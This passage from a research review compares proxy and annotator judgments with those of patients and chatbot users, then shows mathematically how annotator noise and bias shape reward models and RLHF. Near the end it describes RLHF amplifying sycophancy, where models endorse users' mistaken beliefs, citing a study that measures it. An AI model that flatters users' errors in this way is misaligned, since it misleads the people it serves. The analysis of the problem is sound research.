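More contact gives a proxy more events to recall and a better general picture of the person. It appears to help most with things that are hard to see. In Higashi and colleagues' study, proxies who lived with the patient were off by an average of 4.8 points on the fear-of-falling scale, which runs from 10 to 40, compared with 11.0 points for those who lived elsewhere. Seeing the patient every day made a similar difference. However, only seven proxies in this comparison lived elsewhere.

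For physical health, neither living together nor daily contact made a clear difference. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* (Zini and Banfi, 2021) reports a similar result from another study, in which proxies with daily contact agreed with patients about physical function no better than proxies with less contact, perhaps because even an occasional visitor can see physical problems such as a limp.

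An unrelated person who sees someone regularly can be a better proxy than a relative. Rand and Caiels cite a care-home study in which nurses who saw a resident often came closer to the resident's own ratings than relatives who visited less. In the Census Bureau tests, unrelated housemates matched each other's answers slightly more often than relatives did, perhaps because few of the questions were sensitive.

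Proxies who were more confident that they knew the patient were not more accurate either. Those who told Higashi and colleagues that they knew the patient's health "very well" (21 proxies) were off by 7.7 points on fear of falling, compared with 3.8 for those who knew it "pretty well" (nine proxies). With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident proxies more.

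### Relatives and professionals

A relative knows more about the patient's life at home, while a nurse has seen many patients with the same illness. These advantages seem to roughly cancel out. In *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients*, Sneeuw, Aaronson and colleagues (1999) asked 90 hospital patients seven questions about their health and daily lives. A doctor, a nurse and someone close to the patient, such as a partner, each predicted the patient's answers.

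| Proxy | Average intraclass correlation | Answers more than one category away | Same, for social activities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or other close person | 0.52 | 17% | 27% |
| Doctor | 0.45 | 18% | 38% |
| Nurse | 0.46 | 15% | 25% |

The question made more difference than the type of proxy. Averaged over all three types, the intraclass correlation was 0.60 for daily activities and for pain, but 0.37 for social activities. Doctors did worst on social activities, which they would rarely see.

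Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, combined four studies with 1,290 participants and found almost no average difference between relatives' and staff's ratings (standardised difference 0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.19). Relatives and staff still often disagreed about individual residents, and in one of the studies agreement was poor. Both groups could also have been wrong about the residents, since this result compares proxies with each other.

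Rand and Caiels found several other studies in which relatives agreed with patients more than professionals did, especially about feelings, and others that found no difference. A proxy's job or family tie is therefore a weak guide to how far off the proxy will be, unless it determines what the proxy has been able to see.

### The proxy's own burden and mood

If proxies start from their own feelings, a tired or unhappy proxy may imagine that the patient is worse off than they are. Kroenke and colleagues used a scale from 15 to 75 to measure how difficult caregivers found their tasks. Each extra point was associated with 7% to 10% higher odds that a caregiver clearly overstated the patient's symptoms rather than roughly agreeing with the patient. For a ten-point difference, the odds were about 2 to 2.6 times as high.

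Most of the studies Rand and Caiels reviewed on this subject also link burden or depression to lower ratings or a larger gap, although at least two found no link. The link could exist even if burden does not distort the rating. A patient who sees that a caregiver is exhausted may play down their own symptoms, and an unusually demanding patient may be more ill than they admit.

When care home staff are distressed, they may misjudge residents' quality of life, but residents' lives may also be worse. Robertson and colleagues describe a study in which higher staff distress went with lower quality-of-life ratings from both staff (coefficient −10.5) and relatives (−4.6). Relatives did not share the staff's stress, so their lower ratings suggest that residents' lives were worse where staff were more distressed. The larger drop in staff ratings may reflect how much the staff's own feelings affected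 their judgment.

Proxies can also project one particular feeling. In a study that Rand and Caiels cite, proxies who were in a lot of pain themselves overestimated the patient's pain. Depressed proxies underestimated it, which does not fit the idea that low mood makes every rating gloomier. An annotator who finds exclamation marks irritating might assume that the user does too, without being harsh about anything else.

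### Severity and adaptation

Severity of illness is a less certain predictor. Kroenke and colleagues found that caregivers understated symptoms more often when patients reported severe ones. For each extra point in a patient's score, the odds that the caregiver's score was clearly lower were 17% to 60% higher, depending on the questionnaire.

A statistical effect could produce much of this pattern. If caregivers ignored the patients and wrote down random scores, most of those scores would still fall below the highest patients' scores and above the lowest. Even when caregivers know something, grouping patients by the patients' own scores picks out some who happened to answer unusually high or low that day. A fair test would group patients by a separate measure of severity.

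In a study by Sneeuw and colleagues, research assistants graded how active each patient was, from 0 for normal activity to 3 for more than half the day in bed. Large disagreements between patients and proxies occurred in 10% of answers at grade 0, 16% at grade 1, 24% at grade 2 and 10% at grade 3, so proxies did worst with moderately impaired patients. One explanation is that the answers are more obvious when a patient is very well or very ill. But the lowest and highest grades contained only eight and seven patients. An earlier study of stroke survivors used a questionnaire that made finer distinctions among severe problems, and found that disagreement kept rising with severity.

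Cognitive tests are another independent measure. Ediebah, Reijneveld and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of neurocognitive deficits on patient–proxy agreement regarding health-related quality of life*, tested 195 people with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Patients' and proxies' ratings did not differ significantly on average for the 129 patients with intact cognition, but the differences were generally larger for the 66 with impaired cognition. This broadly agrees with the larger glioma study described earlier, in which proxies underrated emotional functioning more when patients were impaired.

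Cognitive problems can make a patient's own answers unreliable, so a larger gap between patient and proxy does not necessarily mean a worse proxy. Even among Sneeuw and colleagues' cancer patients, six reported a high level of fitness when their doctor, their nurse and their partner or another close person all said they could manage only moderate to very light activity. The researchers think some of these patients' answers were wrong.

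Adaptation could explain why outsiders often rate patients' lives lower than patients do. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years may have changed their work, hobbies and idea of a good day. A visitor who imagines losing the use of their own legs thinks mainly of the loss. The two could agree on every fact about the wheelchair user's day and still rate that person's life differently.

It is plausible that patients adapt and their relatives do not, but the studies here mostly offer this as an explanation after finding a gap. If it were true, the gap should grow with time. Yet Rand and Caiels describe a study in which it shrank over the 12 weeks after a diagnosis of advanced cancer. Relatives may have learned more about the patient or adapted too, or 12 weeks may be too short to tell.

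### From patients to users

Annotators face similar limits, although they almost never know the user. For each condition, the table gives the strength of the evidence and the nearest equivalent in AI feedback. The equivalents are analogies, since none of these studies involved annotators.

| Condition | Evidence from proxies | Nearest equivalent for an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Strong, across many illnesses and questionnaires | Whether the request and reply contain what the judgment depends on |
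| Contact with the person | Fair for feelings, weak for physical function | Access to earlier messages or to the user's project |
| Relative or professional | Mixed, with no consistent advantage | Expertise in the subject, which need not include knowledge of the user |
| Burden or mood | Many studies find a link, but its cause is unclear | Tiredness, stress or strong personal tastes |
| Severity | A few studies with independent measures, which conflict | How serious or unusual the user's situation is |
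| Adaptation | Mostly an explanation suggested afterwards | A user who has grown used to a chatbot's habits |

Visibility is the safest basis for a prediction. For a chatbot's reply, it helps to break this down into five questions about what the label depends on:

1. Is it something visible in the text? Anyone careful and competent can check a sum or count the words in a summary.
2. Is it the user's purpose? "Make this shorter" could mean that the user has a word limit or that a colleague found the text dull.
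3. Is it what the user already knows? An explanation may be helpful to a beginner and tedious to someone who wanted only the last step.
4. Is it what happens later? A travel plan may look fine until the user misses a connection.
5. Is it how the user feels? The annotator has to infer this from a few sentences or imagine their own reaction.

A yes to the first question favours the annotator, as long as the annotator has the skill to check. Each yes to the other questions means one more thing the annotator has to guess. The table applies the questions to four tasks.

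| What the label depends on | Checking arithmetic | Fixing code in a private project | Rewriting a personal letter | Comforting someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Almost entirely | Partly: the change itself, but not the rest of the project | Partly: spelling, length and clarity | Slightly: obvious rudeness or dangerous advice |
| User's purpose | Hardly | Some: a quick repair or a lasting one | A lot: to apologise, say, or to end a friendship | A lot: to get advice or to have someone listen |
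| User's knowledge | Hardly, unless the label covers the explanation | A lot: the project's rules and what has already failed | A lot: the history between the two people | Some: what friends have already suggested |
| Later consequences | Hardly | A lot: whether something else breaks | A lot: how the recipient reacts | Some: whether the relief lasts |
| User's feelings | Hardly | Slightly | A lot: whether the letter sounds like its writer | Almost entirely |

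On this basis, annotators should match users most closely on arithmetic, then code, then personal letters, and least closely on comfort. Only studies that compare annotators with the people who asked can show whether this prediction is right.

The ranking of code relative to letters is the least certain part. An annotator with access to the whole project could run its tests and see much of what matters. Without that access, code might well be harder to judge than a letter.

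The five questions may not matter equally, and later consequences are a special case because the user cannot see them at first either. A user and an annotator may both approve a code change that fails the next week. The annotator's label would then be a poor guide to what the user thought after using the code. A researcher testing the prediction should therefore ask users twice, once when they read the reply and again after they have acted on it.

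Users are inconsistent, which also limits how often annotators can match them. This limit may be lower for comforting replies than for arithmetic. If annotators came equally close to the limit on both tasks, the predicted order would be wrong.

A stricter test would compare different judgments of the same reply. Users and annotators could both say whether a rewritten letter contains a spelling mistake, whether it serves the user's purpose and whether it sounds like the user. Their agreement should fall from the first judgment to the last. The same people would make all three judgments about the same letters, so differences between people or between letters could not explain the fall.

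Research on how proxies form answers also suggests which errors to expect. If annotators infer what users want from a general type of user, their predictions should vary less from user to user than the users' actual choices do. If they project their own tastes, their mistakes should lean towards the replies they would choose themselves. Asking each annotator to predict the user's rating and also give their own would show whether they are projecting.

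## Annotators compared with the people who asked or wrote

The most thorough comparison of annotators with the people who asked comes from web search, where companies pay raters to judge results for strangers' queries. A company can't trace the people behind the queries in its logs and hire them as raters, so Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked raters to supply queries of their own.

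### Searchers and strangers

Seven times over 19 weeks, the researchers invited a large pool of paid American raters to look through their Google histories and submit a query they had typed for personal reasons, collecting 23,530 queries in total. In each of six experiments, raters saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side. They picked the list they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query", or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other raters from the pool, with no indication of whose it was. Because the same people rated both their own queries and other people's, a difference in skill or care between two groups is unlikely to explain the results.

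In five of the experiments, the researchers made the worse list by degrading the better one, so they knew which was better, at least on average. They assumed that Google's own order beats a rearranged one. In one experiment they dropped a word from the query, so that "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" became "Chase Freedom double warranty". Choosing the better list scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse list scored −1.

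Owners had a higher average score than strangers in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The differences were small, from 0.003 to 0.049. A difference of 0.049 means that owners scored about five points more than strangers per hundred queries, for example by choosing the better list on five queries where strangers had no preference.

Even a small advantage can save many judgments. To show that one list is better, the 95% confidence interval for the average score has to lie above zero, which requires:

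judgments needed > (1.96 × SD of the scores ÷ average score)²

Because the formula squares the average score, an advantage matters most when the lists are hard to tell apart. If owners average 0.14 and strangers 0.10, with the same SD, owners need about half as many judgments as strangers. If the averages are 0.37 and 0.33, owners need only about a fifth fewer. The table shows how many judgments each group would have needed in the five experiments.

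| How the worse list differed | Owners | Strangers | Saving | Significant difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
| Two high results swapped places with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| Result 21 moved into a list of results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
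| The query lost its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |

The way owners did better than strangers depended on how the results were made worse. When results 42–50 replaced better ones, owners chose the wrong list about as often as strangers but were less likely to have no preference. When a word was removed from the query, owners chose the wrong list less often than strangers, which makes sense because the person who typed "Mastercard" knows whether the word matters.

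Owners had also seen Google's results for their queries before, and might have favoured a familiar list. Familiarity could have helped them in three of the experiments, where the better list was Google's normal top ten. It can't explain their advantage when results 42–50 replaced results 12–20, because neither list resembled what they had seen before.

The queries were not typical either, with about half the usual rate of spelling errors. The researchers could use only 39% to 55% of them because some judgments were missing. The researchers had also encouraged raters to leave out anything highly personal, so the experiments probably missed many searches where a stranger would know least about what the searcher wanted.

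An older study appears to disagree. As Chouldechova and Mease summarise it, Voorhees (2000) used data from TREC, a series of public tests of search systems, to compare judges who had written a search topic with judges who had not. Voorhees concluded that whether the judge had written the topic made no substantial difference to how the systems compared.

The two findings are compatible. Strangers also preferred the better list on average in all five controlled experiments, but it usually took more of their judgments to show this. Their extra errors behaved like noise. Such errors probably matter less to a company comparing two systems than to a developer training a reward model on one judgment per comparison.

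The sixth experiment is more worrying. It compared two versions of a Google ranking method that the company was still investigating, so nobody knew which was better. Strangers rated the change fairly negatively. Measurements from live traffic were much closer to neutral, as were owners' ratings, which differed significantly from the strangers'. If the traffic data reflected what searchers wanted, the strangers were biased. But Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose the two methods or the traffic data, and they acknowledge that readers therefore cannot assess the argument.

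### Emotions in other people's posts

An author's feelings may not show up in the text at all, unlike a searcher's preference, which shows up at least partly in the query. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts that 123 American social media users had written in the past year. The users provided first-party labels by marking every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral".

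Six annotators then tried to identify the emotions the author had expressed in each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, while the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The researchers combined the labels by majority vote, separately for people and for models.

Agreement with the authors was poor. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The table gives three other measures, averaged over the emotions. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotators found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

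F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models did better only because they had higher recall, meaning they found more of the emotions that authors reported. The emotions they named were no more likely to be right than those named by annotators similar to the author. The models also generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but they were still wrong about the author most of the time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

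Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race did slightly better. Scored individually, they had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the others. The gap looks much larger in the majority verdicts for single posts, where the median F1 was 0.29 for annotators like the author and zero for those unlike them. A median of zero means that, for at least half of the posts, the majority verdict contained none of the author's emotions. The voting rule probably explains much of that. If three annotators each pick a different emotion, no emotion gets two votes and the verdict is empty, even if one of them was right.

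When the researchers told the language models the author's age, gender and race, the improvement was statistically significant but almost too small to matter. The experiments on political comments gave a similar result for raters who knew only a person's party.

Accuracy depended more on the posts themselves. Annotators did almost perfectly when the author used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post introducing a pet dove called Toki. Its author had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, and although a reader might guess the love, nothing in the text points to optimism. Many other failures involved posts from Reddit discussions, which annotators saw without the rest of the conversation.

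Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the people who wrote the posts. Li and colleagues found author labels that looked careless, mostly on posts where annotators had done badly, and kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt. Authors also sometimes marked "neutral" on posts with obviously emotional language, and some were labelling posts they had written months earlier. The published results don't show how consistently authors would label the same post twice, so we can't say how closely an ideal annotator could have matched their answers.

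### Predicting choices from a profile

An annotator who knows more about a person than age, gender and race might do better. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave annotators profiles of respondents to an American opinion survey. For each of 300 questions, three annotators predicted which of two answers the person had given. The majority prediction was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing.

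Annotators also said how certain they were. Of their 42 high-certainty predictions, 71.4% were right, compared with 62.0% of the rest. GPT-4's figures were 79.2% and 59.2%. Certainty might help a developer decide which predicted labels to trust, but few predictions were high-certainty. The 71.4% figure is also too imprecise to show that GPT-4's high-certainty predictions were more accurate than the annotators'.

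These are opinions about society, which may be harder to predict than opinions about a chatbot's reply. Dong and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people from 75 countries. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, calculated from the published counts, with a full profile and with only the person's religion.

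| What GPT-4 predicted | With the full profile | With religion only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to opinion questions | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 72.7% | 72.7% |

The full profile did not improve GPT-4's accuracy on chatbot replies. Dong and colleagues suggest that one reply was often so much better that almost anyone would choose it. When that happens, a third party can match most users' choices by judging general quality, without knowing anything about the individual.

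This works less well when the replies differ in something personal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where only one reply in each pair used stored information about the user, an AI judge without special training predicted 59.6% of users' clear preferences. The 13-point gap between the two studies is only suggestive, because they used different judges and different users. But it fits Chouldechova and Mease's prediction that strangers' judgments would become less useful as search engines personalized their results. The same may apply to chatbots, many of which now remember details about their users.

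Dong and colleagues tested human annotators only on the opinion questions, so their results don't show how well people would have predicted the choices in PRISM. Other studies ask annotators to put themselves in a user's place but have no real user's answer to compare with theirs, so they can measure only whether the annotators agree with one another.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read two conversations and chose the system the user would find more satisfying, or said the two were about the same. Two annotators judged each of 175 pairs and agreed on only 47.4% of them (kappa 0.189). When they disagreed, at most one could have matched the user, so on average annotators could have matched users on no more than about 74% of pairs.

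In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked six graduate students to choose the answer to a programming question that would better suit either a beginner or an advanced developer, ignoring whether the code was correct. On 24 comparisons that used standard test questions, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time. On eight comparisons where the question had been rewritten to reflect the imagined user's situation and preferences, they agreed 40% of the time, which was no better than chance.

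The 40% comes from only eight comparisons, so it could easily be far off, and Itzhak and colleagues treat it as inconclusive. The annotators' comments are more useful. They called the task difficult and admitted to skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. Some didn't share or fully understand the preference behind a technical request, such as one for a particular complexity analysis (an estimate of how a program's running time grows with its input), so they could not tell whether an answer met it.

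Agreement did not rise, even though the rewritten questions gave annotators more information about what the user wanted. The rewritten questions also led to longer answers, and the extra details were useful only to annotators who understood them. The researchers had excluded very long answers and comparisons on which their AI judges disagreed too much, so ordinary comparisons would probably have been even harder.

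### Users and outside judges of AI systems

Few studies have users and annotators rate the same answers from a modern chatbot. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to compare their perspectives. The study covered three versions of GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and Jumbo from AI21 Labs, all of which predate ChatGPT.

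In one task, 39 crowd workers edited news article summaries written by one of the models until they were satisfied. At the end of a session, they rated how helpful the model had been. Other workers, who had not used the models, judged a sample of the unedited summaries.

| Model | Edits per summary, in words | Users: helpfulness (out of 5) | Outside judges: consistent with the article | Outside judges: relevance (out of 5) |
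|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 12.4 | 4.20 | 65% | 4.07 |
| Davinci | 14.2 | 3.80 | 57% | 3.70 |
| TextBabbage | 16.3 | 3.40 | 89% | 4.15 |
| Jumbo | 15.1 | 3.30 | 56% | 3.80 |

Users found TextDavinci the most helpful and edited its summaries least. Outside judges rated TextBabbage's summaries highest for consistency and relevance, though the lead in relevance was too small to mean much, but users had to edit those summaries the most.

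This does not show that the two groups would have disagreed about the same question. The outside judges might also have found TextBabbage unhelpful if asked. It copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models did, and copied text is almost bound to be consistent with its source but may still make a poor summary. The study is better evidence that a developer can pick the wrong model by asking outside judges about a quality other than the one users care about most.

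Lee and colleagues also had people write metaphors with the models' help. Users were most satisfied with the metaphors they wrote with TextDavinci, while outside judges preferred those written with Davinci. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there were only seven outside judges.

Their crossword experiment shows users misjudging how much a model helped them, which an outsider could have checked. Each of the 350 participants could ask one of the models for help with a puzzle. They rated TextDavinci's helpfulness at 3.14 out of 5 and the other models' between 1.92 and 2.27. Yet people who used TextDavinci got significantly more letters right on only one of the five puzzles. On another, people with TextDavinci or TextBabbage did worse than those with the other models.

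Users also rated TextBabbage as more helpful than Davinci (2.27 versus 1.92), although they got fewer letters right with it (47% versus 55%). Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent wrong answers misled people. When one user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States" instead of France. Anyone with the solution to the puzzle could have judged the help more accurately than the user. But some people may have been rating more than accuracy, because they also found TextDavinci the most enjoyable to use.

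*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. In this study, 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of the conversations, the worker described an emotional experience of their own. In the other half, the chatbot introduced a randomly chosen topic, such as the piano, and the worker asked about it. The workers then rated each conversation on several scales from 1 to 5.

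For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions "as if they were the users". The table shows rank correlations between the users' ratings and the outsiders' average ratings. A rank correlation measures how similarly the two sets of ratings order the conversations.

| What they rated | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
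| Whether the chatbot was consistent | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Whether its style was like the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | Not asked |
| How engaging it was | Not asked | 0.14 |

Only the correlation of 0.35 was significantly different from zero. With about 50 conversations in each column, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for liking run from about −0.14 to 0.40 in emotional conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 in factual ones. These intervals overlap so much that we can't say outsiders did better on factual conversations.

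The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like measure for more than two raters, was below 0.25 on every question. At an alpha of 0.25, the average of three outsiders' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.5 and could not correlate with users' ratings above about 0.71, even if users were perfectly consistent. At an alpha of 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37. Noise in the outsiders' ratings could therefore explain a good part of the weak correlations. Averaging more outsiders per conversation might have given ratings closer to the users'.

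The published averages can't show whether outsiders were too generous or too harsh, because the users' averages cover all 314 conversations and the outsiders' cover only 96. The researchers also chose those 96 to spread evenly across users' style ratings, so they were not typical of the whole set.

One conversation shows how an outsider can miss something that mattered to the worker using the chatbot. The worker said they had been ready to do their taxes at the weekend. The chatbot guessed first that something unexpected had come up and then that the worker was "cutting it close", and the worker had to correct it both times. The worker rated the similarity in style at 2, while the outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues think that the worker may have felt forced to adapt to the chatbot's casual tone, and that the outsiders noticed only that the styles had become more alike. The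 worker may also have been annoyed at being misunderstood.

In the factual conversations, outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated more strongly with how much users liked the conversation (0.47) than outsiders' ratings of how much they would have liked it as the user (0.35). This is one result among many, it did not appear in the emotional conversations, and Numaya and colleagues mention it only in passing. If it held up in other studies, developers might learn more about users by asking annotators what they can see in the text than by asking them to imagine being the user.

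### Empathy as recipients and onlookers see it

Empathy should be especially hard for an onlooker to judge, because what matters is whether the recipient felt understood. The correlation of 0.27 in Numaya and colleagues' emotional conversations is weak, which fits this expectation, but its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.51, and it was no lower than the correlations for most other questions.

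*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested empathetic, standard and non-empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. As a check, the researchers had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 of the conversations for three aspects of empathy, and the non-empathetic version scored significantly lower on all three. But some participants rated that version as the most empathetic, even though the researchers considered it "abundantly clear" that it was less empathetic.

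The participants may have been right. The researchers and Gemini looked for empathetic language, whereas someone who wants an exercise plan may feel best understood by a coach who gets to the point. But participants may also have given the chatbot high marks because they liked it, or answered carelessly. The researchers' own view is weak evidence here because they knew how they had designed each version.

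Experts can agree about supportive language without knowing how it affected the recipient, which only the recipient can report directly. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on qualities labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. AI judges agreed fairly well with the experts' average, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.72. These figures suggest that people with the right training can recognise soothing language and that AI models can largely reproduce their ratings.

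AI judges may generally resemble outside annotators more than users. Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o score how similar the chatbot's style was to the user's. In factual conversations, these scores correlated at 0.47 with outside annotators' liking for the conversation and at 0.27 with users' liking. A developer who tests an AI judge only against outside annotators could therefore overestimate how well it represents users.

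### How the predictions hold up

Research on health proxies suggested that annotators would do best when the request and reply contain everything the judgment depends on. Li and colleagues' results support this most clearly, since annotators did well when writers named their feelings and badly when they didn't. Dong and colleagues' results also support it. GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time on a set of Reddit posts where one of the two options clearly matched something in the person's profile, but only 59.1% of the time on reactions to upsetting news articles, where the profile contained little relevant information.

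In Numaya and colleagues' study, users' and outsiders' ratings of chatbot consistency had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.21, even though anyone who reads a conversation can see whether a chatbot contradicts itself. Users rated most conversations as highly consistent, with averages of 4.40 and 4.57 out of 5, so there was little variation for an outsider to track, as with diarrhoea among the glioma patients.

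None of these studies properly tests whether contact with the user helps. An annotator can share someone's age group, gender and race without knowing them, so the small advantage of similar annotators in Li and colleagues' study is a poor guide to what an annotator could learn from a user's earlier messages. A proper test would show some annotators only the latest request and others the whole conversation.

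The evidence on expertise is limited. According to Chouldechova and Mease, Bailey and colleagues (2008) found that people who wrote a search topic agreed more with subject experts than with judges who were neither experts nor topic writers. Tiredness may have mattered in Itzhak and colleagues' study, where annotators admitted to skimming, but the researchers did not measure its effect. These studies do not test whether annotators do worse when a user's situation is more serious, or when the user has grown used to a chatbot's habits.

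Another prediction was that annotators who rely on a general idea of what users want would give less varied answers than users do. Numaya and colleagues' figures probably don't support it. The standard deviation of liking scores in emotional conversations was 1.31 for users and 0.79 for outsiders, but each outsider score is an average of three people's ratings, and averaging reduces the spread. Given how little the outsiders agreed, their individual ratings probably varied about as much as the users' did.

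The prediction that annotators are closest to users on arithmetic, followed by code, personal letters and comfort, remains almost untested. The correlation for liking was higher in factual conversations than in emotional ones, as predicted, but the difference could be due to chance. The workers in the factual conversations also had no real need for the information, so an outsider had less to miss than when someone asks a chatbot about their own work or illness. For code, Itzhak and colleagues' annotators judged answers for imagined users, so nobody could check their judgments against real users' preferences.

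## What annotators' errors do to a trained model

A model learns users' preferences less strongly when annotators' labels are noisy, and it can learn the opposite of what users want when the labels are biased. Both effects follow from the formula that turns annotators' choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each reply a positive strength, w, and assumes that a reply's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

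P(A beats B) = w_A ÷ (w_A + w_B)

If a reply's score, r, is the natural logarithm of its strength, then w = e^r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

So the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Solving for the gap gives:

r_A − r_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. During training, the average loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels that favour A, so with enough labels the score gap settles at the log-odds of that share. Real datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair, but this reasoning also applies to features that recur across thousands of pairs, such as length.

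Suppose users prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, and annotators record the wrong choice at random in 20% of cases. A then wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, 56% from correct labels when users prefer A (0.7 × 0.8) and 6% from wrong labels when users prefer B (0.3 × 0.2). The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but with enough labels, A would stay ahead at any error rate below 50%.

Suppose users prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. Annotators have the same bias toward long answers as in the earlier example of a thousand pairs, where they chose the long answer 65% of the time and users chose it 50% of the time. In log-odds, that bias is ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62. Subtracting it from 0.41 gives −0.21, so annotators choose the short answer only about 45% of the time.

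| Type of error | Users' choices | Gap from users' choices | Annotators' choices | Gap from annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: 20% of labels flip at random | A, 70% | 0.85 | A, 62% | 0.49 |
| Bias: 0.62 towards length | Short, 60% | 0.41 | Short, 45% | −0.21 |

Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the short answer's share would run from about 35% to 54%, so the developer might still suspect that users preferred it. With 10,000 labels, the interval would run from 44% to 46%, all below 50%.

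### Why the labels cannot reveal a shared bias

That 45% could mean either that users prefer short answers while annotators are biased towards length, or that users slightly prefer long answers and annotators have no bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that labels can never show which explanation is right. If we subtract the same amount from every annotator's bias towards length and add it to the score of every long answer, the probability of every label stays the same.

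Differences between annotators' biases are easier to find than their average bias, because one annotator will choose long answers more often than another on the same pairs. In a simulation with 60 annotators, Ferrara and colleagues' estimates of individual biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98. But estimating the average bias requires information from outside the labels, such as users' own choices on the same pairs.

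Annotators may share preferences about more than length. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour conventional replies, the kind a model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this preference, and collecting more data does not fix the problem.

### How training enlarges a bias

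The scores then guide the training of the chatbot itself, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. If training works perfectly, it changes the odds of giving reply A instead of reply B as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

Dividing by β widens every score gap when β is below 1. The table continues the length example with a chatbot that initially gives short and long answers equally often.

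| Penalty strength (β) | Short answers after training on users' choices | Short answers after training on annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 11% |

Annotators chose the short answer almost half the time, but with a weak penalty the chatbot nearly stops giving it. This happens because training raises the score as far as the penalty allows, rather than matching how often annotators chose each answer.

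Developers can also generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If long and short answers are equally common and otherwise score the same, even a tiny bonus for length means that a short answer wins only when every candidate is short. That happens 6% of the time with four candidates and 0.4% with eight.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates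 made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

A reward model can favour corrections even if annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the kind of reply that scores higher depends on the average log-odds. If annotators prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, and corrections score higher. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the chatbot almost never agreed with the mistake before training.

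### Tastes that survive training

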